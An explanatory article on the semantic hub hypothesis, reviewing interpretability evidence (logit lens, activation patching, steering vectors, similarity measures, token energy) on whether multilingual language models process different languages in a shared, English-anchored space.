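# The semantic hub hypothesis: do language models represent different languages and modalities in one shared space?

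## How does a language model turn text into a prediction, and how can its inner states be read?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It takes the beginning of a passage, assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, picks one, appends it and repeats the process. It uses the same parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, for everything it handles, including a news report in Chinese, a Python function or the sum "5+3".

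A language model's design does not determine how it represents different languages internally. Its internal states for Chinese text could have little in common with those for English or code. Alternatively, the model could map a Chinese sentence and its English translation to nearly the same internal state, process the meaning in that form, and convert the result back into Chinese at the end. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) proposes that models use a shared space of this kind, and that it lies closest to the language that makes up most of the training text.

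Both arrangements could produce the same text, so researchers can't tell from the output alone which one a model uses. They have to examine the numbers the model computes between input and output, mostly with four tools: cosine similarity, the logit lens, activation patching and steering vectors.

### From text to a prediction

The model first splits its input into tokens, which may be words, parts of words, single characters or punctuation marks. These tokens come from a fixed vocabulary, which has 32,000 entries in Llama-2, the family of open models that *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) examined. Models differ in how they split text. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one later Llama model splits the word "Colosseum" into four tokens.

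A learned table then supplies a vector for each token, meaning a list of numbers (4,096 of them in the smallest Llama-2, 8,192 in the largest). These vectors pass through a stack of layers, 32 in the smallest model and 80 in the largest. The vector that the model holds for one token position after a given layer is a *hidden state*. Other names for it in the literature are "activation" and "latent". Each layer computes an update and adds it to what was there before:

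$$h_i^{(j)} = h_i^{(j-1)} + f_j\left(h_1^{(j-1)}, \ldots, h_i^{(j-1)}\right)$$

Here $h_i^{(j)}$ is the hidden state at position $i$ after layer $j$, and $f_j$ is the computation that layer $j$ performs. Because layers add to the vector and never change its format, what an early layer adds can survive to the end. Many papers call the series of hidden states at one position the "residual stream", a term from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

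The formula also shows that the hidden state at position $i$ depends only on that position and earlier ones. In a ten-token sentence, only the hidden state at the tenth token can reflect the whole sentence. Wu and colleagues therefore compare two sentences by comparing the hidden states at their last tokens.

*Competition of Mechanisms* (2024) writes the update as $x^l = x^{l-1} + a^l + m^l$, where $a^l$ comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier positions, and $m^l$ comes from a feed-forward network, which works on one position at a time. The units of the feed-forward network are its *neurons*. In the simplest design, a neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state, passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function, and adds its output vector to the hidden state in proportion to the result. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim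 and Nanda, 2024) gives an invented example in which attention copies information about the word "Nobel" to the position of the next word, "Peace", and a neuron in the following layer responds to the combination by raising the score of "Prize". A language-specific neuron is one that is active mainly for one language, or whose removal mainly harms the model's performance in that language.

After the last layer the model turns the hidden state into a prediction. Every token $t$ in the vocabulary has an output vector $u_t$, its *unembedding*. The dot product of $u_t$ with the last hidden state $h$ (multiply the matching entries, then add up the products) is the token's score, or logit. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities:

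$$P(\text{next token} = t) = \frac{e^{u_t \cdot h}}{\sum_{v} e^{u_v \cdot h}}$$

The sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to 1. Llama-2 and most other current models rescale the hidden state to a standard size just before this step, which the formula leaves out.

### Training and the dominant language

During training, an algorithm adjusts the parameters so that the final hidden state at each position gives a high probability to the token that comes next in a large body of text. Developers usually save copies of the model, called *checkpoints*, along the way. Researchers can run the same test on a series of checkpoints to find out when a property appeared.

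A model's training text is often mostly in one language, called its *dominant language*. Llama-2's training data is 89.70% English, 0.17% German and 0.13% Chinese. Since the total is two trillion tokens, even the Chinese share is some 2.6 billion, which is why Wendler and colleagues treat Llama-2 as a multilingual model. The dominant language is usually English, but Wu and colleagues also use Baichuan-2, whose dominant language is Chinese, and BLOOM, whose training data is balanced enough that no language dominates. Without models like these, it would be hard to tell whether an effect comes from English itself or from its being the dominant language.

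### Cosine similarity

The simplest way to ask whether a model treats two inputs alike is to compare their hidden states at the same layer. Cosine similarity measures the angle between two vectors and ignores their lengths:

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

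A high cosine similarity means little on its own, because if all the hidden states in a model share a large common component, every pair of sentences will look alike. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a similarity of 0. Adding (10, 10) to both gives (11, 10) and (10, 11), which have a similarity of 0.995, although the difference between them has not changed. Wu and colleagues therefore test whether a Chinese sentence is more similar to its English translation than to an unrelated English sentence.

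A positive result on that test shows that the model's hidden states sort sentences by something that translations have in common. This evidence is correlational, so it does not show whether later layers use the resemblance. It also does not show what the two hidden states share, which could be meaning or just a proper name or numeral that appears in both sentences.

### The logit lens

The hidden state has the same format after every layer, so a researcher can apply the output step early. The *logit lens* does this by multiplying a middle-layer hidden state by the unembeddings and applying the softmax to get the most probable tokens. *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes the result as the prediction the model would make at that layer if the remaining layers added nothing.

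A toy model with two-number hidden states and a vocabulary of three tokens illustrates the arithmetic. Its unembedding vectors are (1, 0) for "flower", (0, 1) for "花", the Chinese word for flower, and (−1, 0) for an unrelated token. Suppose the correct next token is "花" and the hidden state after a middle layer is (2, 1). The dot products of this state with the three vectors are 2 for "flower", 1 for "花" and −2 for the unrelated token. The softmax takes $e^2 \approx 7.39$, $e^1 \approx 2.72$ and $e^{-2} \approx 0.14$ and divides each by their sum, about 10.24, which gives probabilities of about 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01. If the remaining layers add (−1, 2), the final hidden state is (1, 3), and the scores become 1 for "flower", 3 for "花" and −1 for the unrelated token.

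| Hidden state | "flower" | "花" | unrelated token |
|---|---|---|---|
| middle layer, (2, 1) | 72% | 27% | 1% |
| final layer, (1, 3) | 12% | 87% | 2% |

(The second row adds up to 101% because of rounding.) The reading has moved from English to Chinese, and the model outputs "花". The output alone gives no sign that the hidden state was ever closer to the English word. It is disputed whether a reading like the one in the first row means that a model is working in English.

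The same toy example shows how much a reading can leave out. If every vector had a third number, and that number were 0 in all three unembeddings, the hidden states (2, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 50) would produce identical readings, even though they are very different and a later layer could well use the difference. The lens also assumes that a direction means the same thing in the middle of the model as at the end. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces a refinement, the Jacobian lens, that drops this assumption. It estimates how a small change to a hidden state would affect the output on average, and uses that estimate to translate the hidden state before the output step.

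A variant of the logit lens, the tuned lens, trains a separate mapping for each layer so that the reading matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. Wendler and colleagues rejected it because a mapping trained to reproduce a Chinese output would tend to erase the intermediate English stage they were looking for. The plain logit lens scores only single tokens, so it works best on words that are one token long in both languages.

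The logit lens is a probe, meaning a method that infers a property from hidden states, and its evidence is correlational. Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) show in *MicroLens* how misleading such evidence can be. They asked Gemma-3-4B-it, a small open model, for facts such as the capital of the state containing Dallas. With a lens, they could read the state, Texas, at both the position of "Dallas" and the position where the answer comes out, and the two readings looked equally good. Only by intervening could they find a difference between the two positions. Replacing the Texas component with one for California at "Dallas" changed the answer from Austin to Sacramento, but their edits indicated that the model did not use the state at the answer position.

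### Activation patching

*Activation patching* is the most common intervention of this sort. Lincroft and colleagues explain it with two prompts. The source prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", leads to "Paris", and the target prompt, "The Colosseum is in", leads to "Rome". The researcher runs the source prompt and saves the hidden state at one layer and position. Then the researcher runs the target prompt, replaces the hidden state at the same layer and position with the saved one, and lets the later layers run. If the answer changes to "Paris", this is causal evidence that the copied hidden state was enough to change the answer, since everything else in the run was the same.

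The difference between the two prompts determines what a patch tests, which makes patching well suited to questions about language. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a patch from "The Louvre is in" varies only the landmark, while a patch from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt varies only the language. Researchers can use such pairs to investigate whether a model stores landmark and language separately.

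If a patch leaves the answer unchanged, that does not necessarily mean the relevant information was somewhere else, although Lincroft and colleagues interpret it that way. Suppose that a later part of the model needs two inputs, A and B, to give the right answer. Copying A alone from a successful run into a failing one will not repair the answer, because B is still wrong, but copying a bad A into a successful run will break it. If either input is enough by itself, one good input repairs the failing run, and one bad input does no harm to the successful one. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore treat copying from the successful run into the failing one as a test of whether a hidden state is sufficient for a behaviour, and copying the other way as a test of whether it is necessary.

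They also warn that a result holds only for the kind of prompt it came from. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that different ways of corrupting the prompt and scoring the output could lead to different conclusions about the same model. A patch also carries over everything the model had computed at that position, so a successful patch from a Chinese prompt does not by itself show whether the concept, the language or both changed the output.

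### Steering vectors

A *steering vector* is a direction that a researcher adds to hidden states in order to push the output towards some property. The term began with a narrower sense: *Harnessing the Latent Space* (2026) defines it as a vector that makes a model generate one particular sequence exactly. The usual recipe now follows Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. They run the model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and subtract one hidden state from the other at a chosen layer. They then multiply the difference by a strength $c$ and add it at the same layer while the model processes an unrelated prompt:

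$$h' = h + c\,(h_{+} - h_{-})$$

The unmodified model continued the prompt "I hate you because" with an insult, but with the "Love" minus "Hate" vector added, it continued with a declaration of love. Two prompts are enough to compute this vector. Other versions of the method, such as the one in *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (2026), average over many positive and many negative examples before subtracting.

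Steering gives causal evidence that a direction can influence the output, and it can be used to test for representations shared across languages. A researcher can build a vector from English words and add it while the model is continuing a Spanish text. If the model represented each language separately, the English vector should have no systematic effect on the Spanish. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) reports that a vector that works on average may have no effect on some inputs or the opposite of the intended effect, and that high strengths can degrade the text. A careful researcher therefore also checks whether the output is still fluent and compares the vector's effect with that of a random vector of the same size.

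What an edit shows also depends on where the vector comes from and where it is added. In the toy model, subtracting the unembedding of "花" from that of "flower" gives (1, −1). Adding twice this vector to the final state (1, 3) gives (3, 1) and raises the probability of "flower" from 12% to 88%. This shows only that the output step works as designed. In real models, a similar edit works much earlier. When Zahedi and colleagues added a word's unembedding at the last position of a prompt, the word became the top prediction in at least 90% of cases from about the seventh of 34 layers onwards, because the later layers passed the addition along almost unchanged. An edit is more informative when the model still has to use the edited information to work out its answer. In the same study, replacing the component for one country with that for another, at the position of the country's name, led the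 model to give the second country's capital in 73% of pairs at the best layer, compared with none for a random edit of the same size. The edit did not specify the capital, so the model had to retrieve it using the altered state.

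## What does the semantic hub hypothesis claim, and how was it tested across languages?

Wu and colleagues suggest that any system that continues a text can encode what it has read into a representation of its meaning, work out a representation of what could come next, and put that into words. They propose that a language model spreads these steps over its layers, with early layers mapping the input into a representation space, middle layers computing in that space, and late layers, together with the output step, putting the result into words.

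Wu and colleagues propose that every data type passes through the same space in a model. They call this space the semantic hub, after a theory of how the human brain stores meaning. They contrast their proposal with disjoint subspaces, an alternative in which the model reserves a separate subspace (a set of directions) for each data type and shares nothing between them.

### The hypothesis as two inequalities

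Their running example is the Chinese prefix 这篇论文太难, which they translate as "This paper is so hard to". Let $M(x)$ be the hidden state at the last token of a text $x$ after some middle layer. If the model has a shared space, then

$$\text{sim}\big(M(x), M(y)\big) > \text{sim}\big(M(x), M(r)\big)$$

where $x$ is the Chinese prefix, $y$ is its English translation, $r$ is an unrelated English text and sim is cosine similarity. The comparison with $r$ is there because a raw similarity means little on its own.

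The other inequality concerns the next word. A natural continuation of the prefix is "write", or 写 in Chinese. For a model whose dominant language is English, Wu and colleagues predict that

$$\text{sim}\big(M(x), u_{\text{write}}\big) > \text{sim}\big(M(x), u_{\text{写}}\big)$$

where $u$ is a token's unembedding. The model has read only Chinese and is about to output Chinese, yet its hidden state should lie closer to the English word. Nothing in the prefix itself means "write", so this is a prediction about where the model represents what is coming, whereas the comparison of translations is about what the model has already read.

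For the next-word inequality, Wu and colleagues use the dot product as the measure of similarity, which turns it into a logit-lens reading. Both tokens have the same softmax denominator, so it cancels from the ratio of their probabilities:

$$\frac{P(\text{write})}{P(\text{写})} = e^{(u_{\text{write}} - u_{\text{写}}) \cdot M(x)}$$

The ratio is above 1 exactly when the inequality holds, so it is enough to compare two logit-lens probabilities.

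### Sharing, anchoring and causal use

The hypothesis combines three claims. *Sharing* means that inputs with the same meaning lie close together whatever their data type. *Anchoring* means that the shared space lies closer to output tokens of the dominant language than to those of the input language. *Causal use* means that later layers rely on the shared representation, so editing it changes the output predictably. The two inequalities cover sharing and anchoring. Wu and colleagues tested causal use by intervening on the representations, for example using English words to steer the sentiment of Spanish and Chinese continuations.

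Evidence that a model represents languages in a shared space doesn't by itself show that a dominant language anchors that space. BLOOM, which has no dominant language, places translations closer together than unrelated sentences, but its middle layers have no clear latent language. When Wu and colleagues looked up the tokens closest to its hidden states, they mostly found symbols with no obvious meaning.

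A hidden state can also be readable in English without the model using that information. In the experiment by Zahedi and colleagues, for example, "Texas" was readable at the answer position, but the model didn't use it there. That prompt was in English, so it isn't a case of anchoring across languages, but a model could similarly process a Chinese prefix into a state that is readable in English without using that English content to produce its Chinese output.

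### Translations in four models

To test whether languages share one representation space, Wu and colleagues ran 5,260 professionally translated pairs of Chinese and English sentences through four models with seven or eight billion parameters each: the English-dominant Llama-2 and Llama-3, the Chinese-dominant Baichuan-2, and BLOOM. They compared the hidden states layer by layer.

The researchers added the words "This represents" to each English sentence and the Chinese equivalent to each Chinese one. An English-dominant model tends to switch to English after a complete Chinese sentence, so without the added words, its last hidden state would partly reflect a prediction of English text. A switch is less likely in the middle of a sentence. Other templates gave similar results.

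The raw similarities between translations were high, but part of that could come from the template or from a component common to all hidden states. Wu and colleagues therefore subtracted, for each layer, the average similarity of English and Chinese sentences that were not translations of each other. Translations remained more similar than this baseline in all four models, most clearly in the middle layers. BLOOM's result shows that the effect does not depend on a model having a dominant language.

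These are averages over thousands of pairs, whereas the inequality concerns a single pair. The average gap can be positive even if the model represents many sentences as more similar to some unrelated sentence than to their own translation.

The four models date from before 2025, but the result also appears in newer models. *What if I ask in alia lingua?* (2025) repeated the measurement and its baseline on a few layers of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. Languages in which the models gave more similar answers to multiple-choice questions also had a larger gap in hidden-state similarity between translations and non-matching sentences. This is a correlation, and the paper does not claim that the closer hidden states cause the more similar answers.

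### Chinese prefixes and English words

To test anchoring, Wu and colleagues ran Llama-3 on 1,000 prefixes from Chinese Wikipedia. At each layer, they used the logit lens to compare the probability of the actual next token with that of its English translation.

The prefixes had to be filtered heavily because Chinese words often don't match the model's tokens. For example, in 今天是开心的一天 ("Today is a happy day"), only 今天 ("today") is usable. Llama-3 splits the word for "happy" into two tokens, and the dictionary translation of the word for "is" is not a single token. The results therefore cover only words with neat equivalents in both vocabularies, which may well be the words a model most easily learns to represent in a common way.

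In the early layers, neither token was more probable than chance. After layer 17 of 32, the English token was substantially more probable than the Chinese one, and it stayed ahead until layer 31, even though the Chinese token was the correct next word. Wendler and colleagues had already found a similar pattern in Llama-2 with artificial prompts such as word translation, and this experiment extended the finding to ordinary text. In Baichuan-2, Wu and colleagues found the reverse pattern, with Chinese more prominent in the middle layers even when the input was English.

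This comparison can't distinguish closeness to the *right* English word from a general tilt towards English. If every middle-layer hidden state in Llama-3 contained a fixed component pointing towards English tokens, "today" would score higher than 今天, but so might "table" or "river". The same tilt could also lift the English translation above the experiment's other baseline, a uniform guess over the vocabulary. Ruling this out would require comparing the translation with other English words that are about equally common. Wu and colleagues included a control of this kind in one of their experiments on code, where they compared "and" with "or" and "not".

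### How low is the bar for sharing?

Checking whether a sentence's representation is closer to that of its translation than to that of a random sentence is a weak test of shared meaning. Two newspaper sentences picked at random usually differ in topic, names and numbers, and a model could tell them apart by any of these without representing what either says about its topic.

Kargaran, Modarressi and colleagues (2024), in *MEXA*, set a higher bar. They take $n$ sentences in English and their translations into another language, and write $c_{ij}$ for the cosine similarity between sentence $i$ in one language and sentence $j$ in the other. A translation pair counts as aligned only if its similarity beats that of every non-matching pair involving either sentence:

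$$c_{ii} > \max_{j \neq i}\{c_{ij}, c_{ji}\}$$

The score is the share of pairs that pass. With 100 sentences and random similarities, a given pair would pass with probability 1/199, and the chance of five or more passing is about 0.00016, so a high score is very unlikely to be luck. The criterion also avoids the problem of averages, because each pair has to pass by itself. But the competitors are just the other sentences in the collection. A harder test would use near misses, such as a sentence with the same words but with the buyer and seller swapped.

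A larger problem is that both tests compare a sentence only with sentences in the other language, so a model can pass them while keeping its languages far apart. For example, a model's hidden states might have four numbers each, with the first two encoding the language and the last two the meaning. English sentences A and B are (3, 0, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 0, 1), and their Chinese translations are (0, 3, 1, 0) and (0, 3, 0, 1). The similarity between A and its translation is only 0.1, but this is still higher than the similarity of 0 between A and the translation of B. Meanwhile, A and B, which share only their language, have a similarity of 0.9. The table compares this model with one that uses 1 for language and 3 for meaning, so that English A is (1, 0, 3, 0).

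| | Language 3, meaning 1 | Language 1, meaning 3 |
|---|---|---|
| similarity to own translation | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| similarity to an unrelated sentence in the other language | 0 | 0 |
| similarity to an unrelated sentence in the same language | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| closer to its translation than to an unrelated foreign sentence? | yes | yes |
| closer to the average of its own language than to that of the other? | yes | yes |
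| similarity to translation ÷ similarity to same-language sentence | 0.11 | 9 |

Most people would say the model on the right has a shared space but hesitate to say the same of the one on the left. Both models satisfy Wu and colleagues' inequality and the criterion in *MEXA*, but the ratio in the last row distinguishes them. *Understanding LLMs' Cross-Lingual Context Retrieval* (2025) defines a measure of this form, which divides the average similarity between matching samples in two languages by the average similarity between different samples in one language.

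### Language identity in the middle layers

Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, looked for signs that languages are represented separately. They used Llama 3.2 1B, a small model with 16 layers, and 400,000 sentences from the European Parliament, each in Portuguese, Spanish and French. For each language, they averaged the hidden states of all sentences to get a centroid, then checked which centroid each sentence was closest to. At layers 1, 8 and 16, between 98% and 99% of sentences were closest to the centroid of their own language. The clusters overlapped somewhat more at layer 8 than at layer 16 but did not merge.

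They also trained a classifier to recognise about 200 languages from hidden states. Its average F1 score, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1, was 0.91 at the first layer and never fell below 0.88. *CLaS-Bench* (2026) reports a similar result for a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in which a linear probe identified the language with over 99% accuracy from layer 14 onwards.

Martins and Dunn tested whether this merely reflects the input, since Portuguese and Spanish sentences usually contain different tokens. They collected 70 sentences that are valid in both languages, such as "Este documento será publicado esta semana" ("This document will be published this week"). They then put an unmistakably Portuguese or Spanish sentence before each one and measured the hidden states of only the ambiguous sentence. Its position relative to the centroids changed even though its words had not,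 and it changed more in the middle layers than in the first and last ones. So the model used context to identify the language and did not rely only on the ambiguous sentence's tokens.

Martins and Dunn's evidence does not establish their conclusion that language is the main factor organising the space, even when the content is the same. A centroid averages over hundreds of thousands of sentences, so nearly all the differences between sentences cancel out, and what remains is mostly the language. In the table above, every sentence is closest to its own language's centroid in both models, including the one where translations have a similarity of 0.9. A classifier has the same weakness, because it can pick out a small but consistent language component and ignore the rest. These results do rule out a middle layer that discards the input language. However, Wu and colleagues' inequality can hold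 without such a layer, and Martins and Dunn accept that language-independent concepts may exist alongside the language signal.

The degree of convergence also varies by language. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (Tezuka and Inoue, 2025) ran 1,000 questions in each of five languages through Llama-3-8B and plotted the hidden states in two dimensions. Dutch and Italian stayed close to English throughout the layers. Japanese and Korean started far from the other three, moved towards them in the middle layers without fully joining them, and separated again towards the final layers.

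Tezuka and Inoue also found part of the mechanism. They looked for neurons in the first 20 layers whose output moves a hidden state towards the midpoint between English and the other language, and switched off the 1,000 with the strongest effect, about 0.2% of all neurons. This sharply reduced the difference in similarity between translated pairs and non-matching pairs of sentences, while switching off 1,000 random neurons from the same layers had almost no effect. The difference that Wu and colleagues measured therefore depends, at least in this model, on a small set of neurons that bring languages together. More of the difference remained for Dutch and Italian, which Tezuka and Inoue attribute to how close those languages were to English to begin with.

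### Similar geometry in separate subspaces

Wu and colleagues set out to reject the alternative that languages occupy disjoint subspaces. This alternative is hard to recognise because two languages could occupy entirely separate directions while their sentences were still arranged in the same pattern, much as two maps of a city can show the same distances while lying on different tables.

Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A theory of platonic representations in language models*, call the matching pattern *similarity* and use *alignment* only when both languages encode the same information along the same directions. They invented pairs of artificial languages with the same high-level grammar rules but different low-level rules and symbols, then derived what an ideal next-token predictor would compute at each step. In their construction, each language has its own block of coordinates,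 at right angles to the other's. They measured similarity by finding each sentence's nearest neighbours in one language and checking how highly the translations of those neighbours rank in the other. On this measure, the two languages were most similar in the middle layers, as English and Polish are in OLMo-3-7B, a recent open model.

Models can represent different languages similarly even when they share no parameters. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compared models that had each learned only one language, using centred kernel alignment, which measures how closely the pattern of similarities between texts in one model matches the pattern in another. In one comparison, the English and Chinese models scored 0.73 on matching text and 0.24 when the pairing was shuffled. Since two separate models have no common space, a score of this kind can't establish that a single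 model represents its languages in a shared space.

Cosine similarity is the better tool here, which strengthens Wu and colleagues' case. If English and Chinese occupied orthogonal subspaces, the cosine similarity between any English hidden state and any Chinese one would be 0, whether or not the sentences were translations of each other. Wu and colleagues found that translations were more similar than unrelated sentences, so the two languages must share some directions that carry information about content. The size of this difference does not measure how much of the model's computation takes place in those directions.

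### Common directions with different meanings

Even when languages share directions that the model demonstrably uses, those directions may not have the same meaning in each language. Riemenschneider and Frank (2026), in *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, showed this with a one-layer model that learned two invented languages at once. The languages had no tokens in common, and both expressed only addition modulo 113, in which sums wrap around like the hours on a clock.

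For each language, Riemenschneider and Frank found the eight directions along which the hidden states for different answers varied most. Averaged over 20 trained models, the two languages' sets of directions had an overlap of 0.944, where 1 means identical and random sets score 0.211. When they removed one language's directions from the hidden states of the other, accuracy in the second language fell by 99 percentage points. Removing directions taken from an independently trained model lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. These results show that both languages depended on the same subspace.

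Yet the hidden states for the same number in the two languages were nearly orthogonal on average, with a cosine similarity of 0.015. When Riemenschneider and Frank took a problem in one language and read the answer through the other language's output tokens, they got the right number 1.1% of the time, compared with 0.9% by chance.

The reason is that addition does not determine which token stands for which number. If you double every number, 1 + 2 = 3 becomes 2 + 4 = 6, and every other true sum stays true as well. In general, one can replace each number $x$ in a problem by $kx + \delta$ and each answer by $kx + 2\delta$, because

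$$(ka + \delta) + (kb + \delta) = k(a + b) + 2\delta$$

With 112 possible values of $k$ and 113 of $\delta$, there are 12,656 relabellings under which the model would still answer every question correctly. A second task, picking the larger of two numbers, removes the ambiguity. For example, 60 is larger than 50, but doubling modulo 113 turns 50 into 100 and 60 into 7, which reverses their order. Once the models had to learn both tasks, the average similarity between corresponding numbers rose to 0.843. Reading answers through the other language still worked only 12.5% of the time, so similar directions did not make the two languages interchangeable.

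Large models are probably less affected by this ambiguity, because real languages describe a far richer world than addition and their training text contains names, loanwords and translations that link them directly. But the toy model shows why a convincing test of the hypothesis needs several parts. Removing the directions common to both languages establishes that the model uses them. Establishing that they mean the same thing in both languages requires either comparing matching items directly or reading one language's representations through the other. The Chinese-prefix experiment takes the second approach, so the missing comparison with other English words matters.

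Evidence has begun to appear that larger models use representations with a common meaning across languages. *Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) extracted task vectors for recognising emotions in text from English, German, Chinese, Spanish and Russian examples. Vectors from different languages had cosine similarities of 0.94 to 0.96 in Qwen3-8B and 0.85 to 0.93 in Llama-3.1-8B, though a component common to all task vectors could account for some of that similarity. A vector from one language also worked when added to the hidden states for another. This is stronger evidence, because it could not happen if the model kept the two languages in separate coordinates. However, the result concerns the representation of a task, and a model could share tasks across languages more fully than the meanings of individual sentences.

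## Do models trained mostly on English work in English inside?

In a 2024 study of Llama-2, Wendler and colleagues found that the model's middle layers favour English words even when the prompt contains no English, but they did not conclude that the model works in English. Many people assume that chatbots think in English and translate at the last moment; a 2023 Estonian news article, for instance, said this about answers in Estonian. Wendler and colleagues knew of no earlier work that had tested this assumption on a model's hidden states. Later studies found that the preference for English was weaker in models with more multilingual training. Researchers now disagree about whether the logit lens, the tool behind most of these findings, can show whether a model works in English.

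### Prompts with one-word answers

Wendler and colleagues wanted prompts with a single obvious next word that belongs to only one language. This ruled out many tokens, such as "an", which is common in English, French and German. They found 139 Chinese words, mostly nouns, that are a single token in Llama-2's vocabulary and have a single-token English translation.

Three tasks use these words. A translation prompt lists four French words with their Chinese translations, then gives a fifth French word, such as "fleur", and stops where its translation, 花, should follow. A repetition prompt shows four Chinese words, each written twice, then a fifth written once for the model to repeat. A cloze prompt contains two solved fill-in-the-blank sentences and a third for the model to complete, such as a sentence about something that grows in gardens and that people give as a gift.

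At each layer, they applied the logit lens to the hidden state at the last position and recorded the probabilities of the correct Chinese token and its English equivalent. The translation prompts are the most informative because English is neither the source nor the target language. If the model translated directly from French to Chinese, we would not expect the logit lens to show "flower".

On the translation and cloze prompts, the Chinese word and its English equivalent both had a probability near zero in the first half of the layers. Around the middle, the English word's probability rose sharply and then declined, while the Chinese word's probability grew slowly, overtook it and rose steeply in the last five layers. The pattern was the same in all three sizes of Llama-2 (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters) and in Mistral-7B, a model from a different developer. German, French and Russian gave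 similar results. For these languages, Wendler and colleagues added up the probabilities of all tokens that could begin the correct word, and excluded words that start with the same token as their English equivalent.

They also tested Estonian, which Llama-2-7B handles badly. The model never solved an Estonian cloze prompt, although the correct Estonian word had a slightly higher probability in the middle layers than at the end. On the translation prompts, it passed through the correct English words on the way to Estonian, as it did for the better-resourced languages.

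### A general lean towards English

The comparison of English and Chinese tokens in Llama-3 didn't show whether the hidden state was close to the right English word or just to English tokens in general. The Llama-2 study partly answers this, because Wendler and colleagues also measured the entropy of each logit-lens reading, which is a measure in bits of how widely the probability is spread. An even spread over all 32,000 tokens would give about 15 bits. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the entropy on translation prompts was about 14 bits in the early layers and only 1 to 2 bits in the layers where English was more probable, equivalent to a choice between two to four equally likely tokens. A general bias towards English would raise the probability of thousands of English tokens together, so it can't explain such low entropy.

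A fixed component of the hidden state that raises the score of every English token could explain why "flower" beats 花 once the model has narrowed the choice to words for that concept. Suppose the concept adds 5 points to the scores of both words and nothing to "table", and the fixed component adds 2 points to every English token. These contributions total 7 points for "flower", 5 for 花 and 2 for "table".

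| | "flower" | "花" | "table" |
|---|---|---|---|
| score from the concept | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| fixed lean towards English | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| total score | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| probability | 87.6% | 11.8% | 0.6% |

The reading is clearly English, although the concept is equally close to both words. Without the lean toward English, each word would get just under 50%. Llama-2 shows some sign of such a lean. When Wendler and colleagues drew a two-dimensional map of its hidden states and output tokens, the English and Chinese tokens formed separate clusters. The path of the hidden states through the layers crossed the English cluster before it reached the Chinese one. They took this to mean that a hidden state gives a high probability to a whole language as well as to the correct word.

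### Token energy and the three phases

Wendler and colleagues stopped short of saying that Llama-2 works in English because the logit lens reads only a small part of each hidden state. To estimate how much, they defined a quantity called *token energy*. For a hidden state $h$ and a vocabulary of $v$ tokens with unembeddings $u_t$, it is the square root of

$$E(h)^2 = \frac{\frac{1}{v}\sum_{t}\cos^2(u_t, h)}{\frac{1}{v^2}\sum_{s}\sum_{t}\cos^2(u_s, u_t)}$$

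The numerator measures how closely the hidden state lines up with the average token, and the denominator measures how closely tokens line up with each other. A token energy of 1 means the hidden state is about as close to the tokens as they are to each other. A value of 0 means it is at right angles to every token, so the logit lens can't read anything from it.

In the toy model from the first section, the unembeddings are (1, 0, 0) for "flower", (0, 1, 0) for "花" and (−1, 0, 0) for an unrelated token. The hidden state (2, 1, 0) has squared cosines of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.8 with these, which average 0.6. The average over all pairs of tokens is 5/9, so the energy is $\sqrt{0.6/0.556} \approx 1.04$. Changing the hidden state's third number from 0 to 11.4 leaves all three scores unchanged but lowers the energy to 0.20, because less than 4% of the squared length then lies in directions that affect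 the scores.

In the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2, token energy was also about 20% for most of the way through the model. Together with entropy and the most probable language, it divides the 80 layers into three phases on the translation prompts:

| Layers | Entropy of the reading | Token energy | Language that dominates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | about 14 bits | about 20% | none |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | about 20% | English |
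| 71–80 | low | rises to about 30% | Chinese |

Wendler and colleagues suggest that the first phase assembles tokens into words and larger units of meaning. In the second, the model works in an abstract "concept space", where a hidden state lies near all the words that could express a concept, in any language. The English words are closest because so much of the training text was English. But most of the hidden state holds other information, such as the context and the target language. The third phase picks the word in that language and discards information that isn't needed to predict the next token.

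They illustrate this with a sphere. Language varies from left to right, with English on one side and Chinese on the other, and sweetness varies from front to back. The vertical direction is free for everything else. A hidden state starts at the top, far from all words. It moves towards the concept "sweet", which brings it nearer to the English word, and then round to the Chinese side. On this account, the model's common language consists of concepts biased towards English. The model goes through these concepts to reach the Chinese word, and doesn't first write an English word and then translate it.

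The token-energy figures support only part of this account. They show that the logit lens misses most of a middle-layer hidden state, but not that the missed part consists of concepts. Token energy was just as low in layers 1 to 40, where the lens reveals no concept, and it was still only about 30% in the last layers, where the model is about to produce a specific Chinese word. Low token energy is therefore not enough to show that a hidden state represents concepts rather than words. Wendler and colleagues acknowledge that they know little about the structure of the concept space.

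### Does tokenization cause the detour?

On the repetition prompts, the English word still came first in most languages, even though the model only had to copy a word, possibly because it has to understand the prompt to see that the task is copying. But the English stage was weaker than on the other tasks, and in Chinese the probability of the correct word rose together with that of its English equivalent, or even faster.

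Wendler and colleagues suspect that tokenization causes this. They chose only Chinese words that were single tokens, while 55% of the French words, 43% of the German ones and 13% of the Russian ones were single tokens. They argue that the detour through English seems smaller when a language has its own token for a word. If so, languages that the tokenizer breaks into many pieces would have a second disadvantage besides longer inputs, because their words would depend more on an English-biased representation.

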